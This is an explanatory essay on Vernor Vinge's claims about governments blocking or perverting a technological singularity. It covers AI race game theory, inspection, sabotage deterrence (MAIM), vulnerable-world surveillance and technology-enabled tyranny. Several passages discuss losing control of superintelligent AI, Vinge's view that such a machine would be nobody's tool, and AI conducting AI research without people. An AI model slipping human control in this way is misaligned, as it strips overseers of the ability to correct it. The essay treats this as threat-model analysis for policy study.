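# Whether governments could block or pervert a technological singularity, and how states might use advanced technology for tyranny

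## Vernor Vinge's two claims about governments and the singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people use technology to create an intelligence greater than their own, after which past experience no longer helps anyone predict what happens. The person most closely associated with the idea is Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He published his first story in 1965 and later won Hugo Awards, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

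In a 2007 interview, Vernor Vinge said that governments would find it very hard to block a singularity, short of blowing up the world, and that he found it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert one. He added that technology could enable a new level of government tyranny. He made these claims in only a few sentences, and their implications depend heavily on what he meant.

### What Vinge meant by the singularity

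Vinge used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982 and first put it into print in the magazine Omni in January 1983. In the Omni passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry, he compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He gave a fuller account ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) identified the singularity with the use of technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

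Vinge reasoned that animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, which requires testing each variation on living creatures, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. A mind that ran such mental trials far faster still would surpass people roughly as people surpass animals, and it could work on designing even better minds. Vinge credited this last step to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be docile, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

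Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point where a model that has worked well stops working, not something going to infinity. Replying to critics in 1998, he reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that people could understand less well than past advances. Several of the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, objected to the second claim because Vinge had often put it more strongly, calling the world after a singularity unknowable. His intuition was still that the strong version was right, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and settled for the milder "less knowable".

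Vinge saw four routes to the singularity. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The interface between person and machine might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and in notes added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge remarked that the fourth does too, indirectly. By 2012 his list had grown to five, and in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* Vinge (2012) thought there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would get there first. Having several routes makes the singularity harder to stop. Vinge observed in 1993 that people were already advancing the human-machine route without recognising it, and a ban on AI research would not affect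 most of that work.

Vinge estimated the date of the singularity by extrapolating from the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for about thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by that range in 2003 and again in 2007. He also allowed that it might never come, and by 2003 he thought the strongest argument for this was about software, since engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still not know how to organise it.

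### What he said in 2007

The interview grew out of Vinge's closing talk at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference in Washington in May 2006. The journalist Wendy Grossman covered the talk for the Guardian, and Boing Boing (2006) carried her account. Vinge spoke of a "great conspiracy against human freedom", but in his account the conspirators never have to meet, because defence departments, police, tax collectors and copyright owners each have their own reasons to want control over the hardware that everyone uses. He imagined a Secure Hardware Environment, a standard that reserves a small part of every chip, and some of its bandwidth, for regulators. Nobody would need to confiscate older machines, because they would become obsolete and their replacements would have the feature built in.

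In Pelican Crossing's *Computers, Freedom, and Privacy XVI* (2006), Grossman quotes Vinge on the government's "almost implacable advance" towards total information awareness, which he thought opponents could at best slow down.

Mike Godwin, a contributing editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, interviewed Vinge in the weeks after the conference, and Reason published the interview in 2007 as *Superhuman Imagination*. Godwin asked whether pervasive monitoring and control might stall the singularity. Vinge answered that if the singularity can happen, it will (in 1993 he had given competition as the reason). "Except for their power to blow up the world", he said, governments would have "a very hard time blocking the Singularity". He found it "somewhat more plausible" that they might pervert it, and quoted a newspaper headline from a story whose author he could not remember: "Today Parliament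 Met and Abolished the People". He thought his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky* had shown how a government could use technology "to create a whole new level of tyranny".

Vinge hedged both claims and attached no probabilities to them. "A very hard time" does not mean "impossible", and something somewhat more plausible than a very hard task can still be unlikely. In the novel, the singularity never happens and the tyrants use lesser technology, so the warning about tyranny would still apply even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind.

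Vinge did not define his terms, and the evidence is hard to weigh without definitions. Here, blocking a technology means preventing anyone anywhere from building it, or delaying it for decades. A law that delays one company for a year does not count. Perverting a technology means letting it arrive but using it to serve rulers against the people they rule. Tyranny is rule that the governed can neither check nor remove, and totalitarianism is tyranny that also tries to control private life and thought.

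Vinge's own writings make it hard to see how a government could pervert a singularity. If a superhuman machine is nobody's tool, a government can't use it as one. And if the world after a singularity is strictly unknowable, nobody can say that a government will have bent it to its purposes. The claim that governments could pervert a singularity makes sense under the milder version of unknowability that Vinge retreated to in 1998. It makes more sense when applied to the years before the singularity, when machines grow very capable but still do what their owners want, or to the routes to a singularity in which people remain part of the superhuman mind.

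### What "blow up the world" covers

Read literally, the exception means a nuclear war that ends civilisation, and the rest of the interview supports this reading. When Godwin asked what might prevent the singularity, Vinge put physical disasters first. Among existential threats, he thought the most likely was nuclear war between nation-states, above all between states that follow a strategy of mutual assured destruction, under which each side deters the other by being able to annihilate it. He recalled 1970 to 1990 as a period when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days. The other obstacles he named were technical: people might never work out how to connect the parts of a thinking machine, or might have badly underestimated the brain. He did not list laws or treaties. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge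 (2007) used almost the same words about nuclear war and called a return to mutual assured destruction "a very plausible civilization killer".

Taken this way, the exception concedes very little, because a government that blocked the singularity by ending civilisation would also destroy what it was trying to protect.

The exception can also cover any overt force, including open threats to destroy people, factories or machines. A state might bomb a rival's computing centres or the factories that make its chips, and leave the rest of the world intact. Vinge did not say the exception was this broad, and one of his earlier remarks counts against it. In his 1998 replies he agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that using weapons of mass destruction, perhaps by small groups, would probably have little effect on technical progress. If that is right, force would have to be nearly total to work.

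But Vinge did not always think computing was so robust. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described to systems programmers a future in which computers stop working, and he identified semiconductor technology as the weak point. He called attack by electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys circuits, an "obvious and credible threat". He did not connect this with a government that wanted to halt AI, but his scenario suggests that computers could stop working without humanity dying out, which leaves room for more selective force.

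### Why one claim can be true without the other

Blocking a technology and perverting it require different powers. To block it, a state must reach every place where someone might build it, including enemy territory, and keep doing so for decades. To pervert it, the state needs to control only the people and machines within its own borders. A government far too weak to block a technology may therefore be strong enough to pervert it. Tyranny remains possible even if a ban fails, and one government's seizure of the technology does not show whether an alliance of governments could have blocked it.

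In the 2005 talk, Vinge treated the singularity and what he called ubiquitous law enforcement as separate scenarios, two of four he laid out for the future of computing. Under ubiquitous law enforcement, a state can detect and punish every breach of its rules through devices present everywhere. Vinge assumed this would take only a few more years of better hardware, along with some "spectacular (and malignant) improvements in software". He had presented the scenario as early as 1996. In *The Panopticon Singularity*, the novelist Charles Stross also distinguished Vinge's singularity from an all-seeing police state, which he warned the technologies behind a singularity might also make possible.

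The claims are connected in one way, which Godwin's question was about. A state that could watch every computer on Earth would be better placed to stop people from building a superhuman one, and it would also be much closer to tyranny.

### The illusion of freedom

Vinge also told Godwin that the abuses he had described in Washington might "turn out to be irrelevant", for an economic reason. A modern economy depends on millions of people who need to be happy and creative to do their work, so governments, in the United States and elsewhere, have an interest in giving them at least the illusion of freedom. But these people are more diverse, more resourceful and even better coordinated than any government, and computer networks add to their advantage. To satisfy them, the illusion may need to be "more like the real thing than any society has ever achieved".

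The argument depends on that last step, because economic interest alone gives rulers a reason to fake freedom for as long as the fake works. The public's alertness is supposed to make faking too difficult. Vinge expected a new populism with an "automatic, preternatural vigilance", but he offered no evidence that people would be so vigilant.

A more serious problem is that the argument depends on rulers needing their subjects. Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that productive work would become the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and that true technological unemployment would arrive as the singularity drew near. He also repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer need citizens. If so, the protection described in the 2007 argument weakens as the singularity approaches. People would keep their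 bargaining power if superhuman intelligence came from them working together over networks, as Vinge in 2012 thought it well might, but they might lose it if it came from machines that can work without them.

### Vinge on freedom and technology, before and after

Vinge approached these questions as a libertarian. He told Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, that he had met the movement's ideas around the 1980s and that David Friedman's book *The Machinery of Freedom* had preoccupied him for months. He believed that technology helped freedom in one respect, because a society with little or no government is far more workable where there is peace, high technology and enough wealth that people do not live at the edge of death. In 1999 he worried that if progress stopped, a static utopia with nowhere for the discontented to move to might be hard to sustain. He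 quickly added that "a tyranny's hard to sustain too", which is in tension with any suggestion that technology could make a tyranny permanent.

By 2010 he saw opinion on the subject as a pendulum. In notes for a talk on technology and populism, Vinge (2010) wrote that until about 1984 most people shared George Orwell's fear that technology would let the state crush freedom permanently. From then until near the end of the century, more people came to hope that computer networks would raise individuals above the state; his example was Tim May's "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". Since the late 1990s some had feared that the state and the big media companies would regain control. He cited the programmer John Walker, who in *The Digital Imprimatur* (Walker, 2003) described his pessimism as a complete reversal of the almost unbounded optimism he had felt between 1994 and 1999.

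Vinge's own forecast in 2010 was "none of the above". He thought a broad populism might win out, with tens of millions to billions of members from every part of humanity, connected by networks that let them all see the whole. He saw one very dangerous possibility along the way, in which the government of a large country encourages a nationalistic populism by putting up physical barriers around its part of the network. The movement that grew up inside could come to dominate the government's original policies, so that the rulers would lose control of the perversion they had begun.

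In a 2012 interview excerpted in the obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), cyberspace pioneering sci-fi author*, Vinge said it was still unclear whether computers favour tyranny or liberty. He was betting on liberty, but said "it's not an obvious win in either direction".

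## The argument that only force could stop the technology

Vinge's reason for thinking that governments could not block a singularity was that they compete with one another. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay he gave at the NASA symposium, made the case in one short paragraph. Progress towards a singularity would continue, he wrote, even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

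1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will pursue it, whatever laws or customs forbid it.
3. A country that bans the technology therefore only makes sure that someone else gets it first.
4. Governments can see this coming, so even frightened governments will carry on.

In 2007, Vinge added the exception for blowing up the world. It fits the argument well because destroying the world would stop even the people who ignore laws.

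He also argued that competition would undermine safety rules built into the machines. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human rivals would favour the more dangerous kind.

The first premise is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool. If he was right, the final step gives its builder no advantage, and a government that believed him would have no competitive reason to take it. The argument still holds if governments can't tell which step is the last. Vinge thought this likely, since he expected the event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who set it off. But the argument then depends on what governments believe about the danger, which he treated as irrelevant in the original paragraph.

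### The argument as a game

A simple game shows how much of the argument follows from competition alone. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to develop the technology or abstain. The payoffs are invented, with A's first in each pair:

| | B abstains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A develops** | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B abstains, A gets 10 by developing and 0 by abstaining. If B develops, A gets 0 by developing and −10 by abstaining. Developing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both develop. Promises make no difference, because even a state that completely trusts its rival's promise does best by breaking its own. This is the simplest form of Vinge's argument, and it is valid given these payoffs.

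It is also odd for the two states to want a ban under these payoffs, since each gets 0 whether both develop the technology or both abstain. The table omits the danger that Vinge's governments are in deadly fear of.

### When development could ruin everyone

Suppose that development by one or both states ruins everyone with probability p, and that ruin is worth −100 to each state. A state that develops alone can now expect 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. If p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, this payoff is negative, so a state that expects its rival to abstain does better to abstain too. Mutual abstention is then stable, meaning that neither state gains by developing alone.

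Mutual development remains stable too. If B is going to develop regardless, A faces the danger whatever it does. A would get −10(1 − p) − 100p by abstaining and −100p by developing, so developing is better for any p below 1. Two governments could therefore race towards what both consider a probable disaster because each expects the other to do so.

Whether states abstain depends on how much they trust each other. In this game, a state should abstain if it thinks the chance that its rival will abstain is at least (1 − p)/10p. That threshold is 40% when p is 20%, and only 10% when p is 50%. A ban under these conditions needs some trust, but much less than people usually suppose.

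The calculation also assumes that a second project adds nothing to the danger. If each project carries its own independent risk p, a state that joins the race makes its own position worse, and above p = 1/10 abstaining is better whatever the rival does. AI is probably closer to this second case. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a similar conclusion. According to the Washington Examiner's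 *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they found that a race to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, would be self-defeating because it would raise the risks of war and of losing control of the machines.

Governments may still accept considerable danger. The scientists of the Manhattan Project checked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that they had found a 1% chance that it would, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. On the payoffs above, this would have been rational, since 1% is far below 1/11.

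A higher figure might not stop them either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) In the game, such a preference means a larger penalty for coming second. If the penalty is 50 instead of 10, the trust a state needs when p is 20% rises from 40% to 77%.

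James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, gives a reason to think the penalty for coming second is smaller. He doubts that AGI will allow a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a system under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and other means of delivery. If he is right, a nuclear power that came second would lose wealth and influence but could still deter an invasion. If that penalty is only 2, the necessary trust falls to about 12%. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so even if Fearon is right, it would help only if they agreed with him.

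### What inspection can do

Inspection can weaken the case for racing even if the technology is perfectly safe. Suppose p is again 0 and the two states agree to abstain. Inspectors catch and stop a cheating state with probability d, leaving it with −20. The expected value of cheating is then 10(1 − d) − 20d, or 10 − 30d. This is negative if d is above 1/3, so a state whose rival keeps the agreement has no reason to break it.

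Deterrence depends as much on the penalty as on the inspectors. If the penalty is F instead of 20, the critical value of d becomes 10/(10 + F). With a penalty of 5, inspectors must catch two cheats in three. With no penalty beyond stopping the project, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain, because the cheat loses nothing by trying. The penalty could be lost trade, a cut-off supply of chips, or an air raid, and only the air raid is overt force.

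Danger and inspection also reinforce each other. If p is 5%, which is too low to make abstention stable by itself, inspectors need to catch only about 18% of cheats.

Vinge's first premise still holds, because developing the technology first is an advantage in every version. His third premise is not always true, because a ban ensures that someone else gets there first only if someone else can develop the technology in secret or bear the penalty. The conclusion that even frightened governments would carry on holds when they think the danger is slight or deeply distrust each other, and when inspection is poor or penalties are light. Inspection can help prevent development, a task that Vinge's exception leaves to weapons.

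A ban is harder to maintain when more than two parties could build the technology. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping to the ban, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three parties and 36% with twenty.

Inspectors would also need enough access to verify compliance. In the RAND collection, arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for treaties, because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined, and often so nearly identical, that verifying an agreement would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Their concern is mainly that inspectors couldn't tell these uses apart, so a ban on all training above a certain size would avoid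 some of this problem. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without asking what the AI was for, but they would still need to tell whether a large data centre was training a new system or running an old one.

### Secret programmes and working bans

In a reply to people who wanted to prevent a singularity, the futurist Jamais Cascio argued in *Open the Future* (2004) that a ban would make matters worse, because efforts to control powerful technologies drive the work underground, into secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. He shared Vinge's view of competition and argued that no nation, whatever treaties or United Nations resolutions it had signed, would risk a "singularity gap", a rival's clear lead in such technologies. He thought governments would worry more about that lead than about the disruption the technologies might cause.

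Cascio's alternative was for researchers to publish their work so that millions of people could look for flaws and build defences, as programmers do with open-source software. He had opposed Bill Joy of the computer company Sun Microsystems in a debate in April 2000. Joy wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology much as governments control nuclear weapons.

Cascio's worry about secrecy amounts to a claim that d will be low. He mentions hidden weapons laboratories but doesn't compare them with what states would have built in the open, so we can't tell whether bans failed or just didn't stop every project. A hidden AI project would also have to conceal its chips and electricity supply. If he is right, though, a ban could fulfill the other half of Vinge's warning by leaving the technology to the agencies least answerable to the public. Openness also has a drawback if each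 additional project adds to the danger, because it increases the number of groups able to start one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that technologies can't be stopped. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States also strictly regulates new drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. They think it regulates most of these far too much, and find it absurd that humanity, which is so good at obstructing medicine and housing, would not obstruct a technology that would kill everyone.

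Most of these examples don't answer Vinge, whose argument was about people a ban doesn't reach. American rules on drugs and hairdressers bind people inside the United States, and a country gains no military advantage by leaving hairdressers unlicensed. Nuclear technology is the relevant example. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons after several of them had built some.

Domestic laws also depend on force, though contrasting laws with bombs obscures this. A licensing requirement works because police can enforce it, and most people comply without being forced because they can predict the penalty. A treaty could work the same way if every signatory knew in advance what would follow a breach. But no world police force exists, so the other signatories would have to impose the penalty themselves, and each would need to believe that the rest would do so.

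Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on belief than on enforcement. They argue that people who say nobody can stop the race haven't understood that the winner dies too. In the game, this means a very high p. At 90%, a state should abstain if it sees even about a 1% chance that its rival will abstain, and a ban needs almost no enforcement. But every government able to build the technology would have to share their estimate. A government that put the risk at 5% would still expect to gain from cheating, and the ban would again depend on inspectors and penalties.

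### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Vinge that a treaty alone would fail, because states will not honour a halt to superintelligence unless it is backed by a threat of force. They disagree with him about how much force would be needed. A state might dominate all others if it alone controlled a superintelligence, or destroy them all if it lost control of one. Rivals would not accept either risk, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that came close to building one. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

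The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage. It might then use insiders or hackers to quietly degrade a rival's training run so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and after that bomb the building, as states have bombed nuclear plants. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Many of these actions stop short of overt force, and all but the last step are far less extreme than blowing up the world.

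Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the standoff stable by making the escalation ladder clear beforehand, building data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections, carried out partly by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim knows who launched it. AI progress comes in small increments, none of which obviously justifies an attack, and developers might conceal it by spreading the training over many sites. An attack might also fail, or the victim might rebuild elsewhere. Threats to attack may not be credible, because the victim can threaten to retaliate. American nuclear policy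 in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this judges their scheme by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, unlike nuclear deterrence, and cite the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a model. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who did it. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They add that red lines don't need to be exact, since nobody knows precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out.

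Their reply on retaliation is fair, but states would still have trouble seeing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says a state could miss a real advance, or could mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. The second error is more damaging than it looks, because it punishes states that keep the agreement. If such a state has a one-in-four chance of suffering the penalty of 20 anyway, the detection rate needed to deter cheating in the earlier game rises from a third to a half.

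Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state which halts its programme under threat loses the programme, and a state which ignores the threat and is attacked loses much the same thing. This is the case in which F is zero. Sabotage might stop the project, but the threat of sabotage gives nobody a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would alert everyone else to its intentions and justify stronger measures. They also say that MAIM need only hold off the most destabilising projects "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable. Even if MAIM works, then, it only delays those projects, and blocking the technology would require decades of delay.

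Other researchers at RAND would rather make the race less frightening than threaten to stop it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Neither proposal would block the technology, but both would reduce the harm of coming second, the harm that makes mutual abstention so hard to reach.

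### Whether a ban needs a police state

Even a ban that worked might do more harm than good. *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023), a post on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2, sets out a common version of this objection: controlling AI will take pervasive monitoring and widespread restrictions, only an autocratic world government could impose them, and such a government would be terrible, so the risk from AI can't be that bad. Wood offered this as an example of denial, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because the harm a remedy would do has no bearing on how large the risk is. The first two claims are more serious. If they are true, anyone who wanted to block a singularity to keep people free would have to build the kind of state that Vinge feared.

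Bostrom makes the best-known argument for such monitoring. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

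Bostrom describes several ways a technology could devastate civilisation, two of which are relevant here. In the first, destruction becomes easy. He imagines a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomber could not devastate civilisation, but he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. In the second, only powerful states can do the damage, but they have strong incentives to do it, for example because the side that strikes first in a nuclear war can expect to survive.

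Preventing the first kind of disaster could require what Bostrom calls a High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to computers, where AI software would flag suspicious behaviour. Officers would look at the pictures and decide whether to send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output, and that it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

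For the second kind of danger, Bostrom argues for a global authority that could settle disputes and enforce bans between states. Watching citizens does little to stop governments from threatening each other, and he notes that the bloodiest wars have relied on states with strong control over their people. He lists AI among the technologies that might create this kind of danger. A race between two or three governments to build a superintelligence fits it well, so his case for universal surveillance does not apply to such a race.

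He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, which he calls an open question, or say whether surveillance would be worth having overall. He warns that better social control could help despots survive rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics often misread him on this.

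The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer came closer to endorsing the surveillance state, though reluctantly. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presented the one argument against liberty that he found hard to answer. He calculated that if humanity lasts another million years at about its present numbers, some 100 trillion people have yet to live, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 100 million lives. He argued that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that nearly all of them are "pervertable", meaning that whatever can do great good can also do great harm. If these trends went far enough, a single person could destroy everything at little cost, and somebody among the world's eight billion people would do it.

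Huemer considered two remedies short of tyranny. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but might not foresee which ones those were. People could build defences, but destruction is usually cheaper than protection. He recalled that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet Union that the United States would answer a missile shield by building more missiles, because missiles cost less than the means of stopping them. That left constant monitoring of everyone, government officials above all. He ended by asking his readers for a better idea.

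One of them replied that the state is the deadliest tool any small group has ever held. Huemer agreed, but said that this didn't solve the problem of dangerous individuals. When others suggested moral education or genetic change, he answered that evolution already gives people a drive to survive and culture teaches them not to kill, yet suicides and murders still happen. These influences make such acts rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each end the world.

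*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. That is true, but one person in a million would still be 8,000 people. Its more fundamental objection is that continued technological progress is not guaranteed. Surveillance looks unavoidable in Huemer's argument because he assumes that everyone will eventually have the dangerous technology. If governments can stop its development while only a few organisations are able to pursue it, they will never need to monitor the whole population.

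Bostrom dismisses a halt to all technology as hopeless and ruinously expensive, but he thinks it makes sense to give up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make bombs easier to build. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, goes further. He thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. There may be no defence against some of them except to suppress the research that leads to them.

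### How much computing power the technology needs

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case about AI in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*. They say that building a leading AI system currently takes a huge supply of electricity and an extraordinary number of specialised chips, and that hardly anyone owns even dozens of these chips. Governments could therefore stop the work, they argue, by controlling large data centres. This would intrude on ordinary life no more than nuclear controls do, and people could keep using the chatbots they already have. The treaties Yudkowsky and Soares want would bind governments as well as companies, so the ban wouldn't hand the technology to the state.

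For now, this answers the police-state objection. Inspecting a few hundred industrial sites isn't mass surveillance, and the owners of those sites have never had the privacy people have at home. But the answer depends on how much compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, developers need. The amount needed for any given ability falls as chips and methods improve. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that if progress continues, people could do meaningful AI development on a laptop in perhaps ten years.

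An invented example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 specialised chips today. If the requirement halves every year, it drops below 100 chips after ten years and reaches a single chip after about seventeen. For the first decade, government inspectors would need to check only industrial sites and large buyers. If the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, it reaches a single chip after ten and a half years. By then anyone with a computer could break the ban, where once only a few organisations could, and AI would have moved from Bostrom's second kind of danger to his first.

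Falling requirements would also weaken the other means of enforcement. Inspectors would find it harder to spot cheating, and saboteurs would have no obvious building to attack. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that states which valued stability might agree to keep their compute centralised and exposed to attack. That would work for states, but not for people who never joined the agreement.

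A ban could slow the fall by covering better chips and methods as well as large training runs, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Chips are easier to control because inspectors can visit the factories that make them. Methods are ideas, which researchers can work out on paper or test on small machines. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, a government tries to suppress an idea by closing the physics departments, but the dismissed students try to guess the secret and some succeed. Scientists abroad also discover it independently. A ban on AI research would not need to hide its reason, but governments would still have to police what scientists study and publish. This would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but considerably more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

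Bostrom points out that nobody could set up a reliable system of mass surveillance overnight, so a government that expected to need one would have to start years ahead. He suggests that it might build the system and keep it on standby. A government that expected the compute requirement to fall quickly would have the same reason to build early, and its successors would inherit the equipment even if the danger never came.

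## The argument that technology could remove the limits on tyranny

No tyrant has ever stayed in power through surveillance equipment alone, because rulers also need people to carry out their orders and others to obey them. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought this protected everyone. He argued that any politician who defies public opinion will fail, whether he is an autocrat or an elected official. Caplan (2008) quotes this argument in an article on Mises.

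The history of the last century is less comforting. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought totalitarian states down (80,000 Hours gives careers advice to people who want to work on large problems). Other limits did not topple rulers but restricted what they could do while they lasted. For each of the main limits, somebody has described a technology that might remove it:

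| Limit on the ruler | Technology that might remove it |
|---|---|
| Watching people takes a large staff | AI that listens, reads and reports |
| The state enforces most laws only now and then | Sensors and software that detect every breach |
| Soldiers and officials can refuse orders | Autonomous weapons and AI administrators |
| The state needs its citizens' work and taxes | AI that does the work |
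| Rulers die, and their successors change course | Longer lives, screening of successors, AI that carries out a dead ruler's wishes |
| Freer countries do better, and people notice | AI that lets one state dominate the rest, or lets a closed country keep up |

### The cost of watching people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how much labour it took to watch a population before computers could help. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, which means the Stasi had about one full-time employee for every 176 people.

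At the same ratio, a country of 1.4 billion people would need about 8 million officers and 16.5 million informers. If each officer cost the state $15,000 a year, a modest figure invented for illustration, the officers alone would cost about $120 billion a year.

In *The Panopticon Singularity*, written in 2002, Charles Stross based his argument on the difference between surveillance by people and surveillance by machines. A human organisation gains less from each recruit as it grows, because its members have to coordinate with one another, and past a certain size it takes a noticeable share of the country's workers. Automated surveillance only needs more machines, which keep getting cheaper. Stross thought it might even become more efficient as it spread. Most email passes through a few large providers, so someone who taps their servers sees nearly everyone's messages, while tapping a single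 server reveals only those of its own users.

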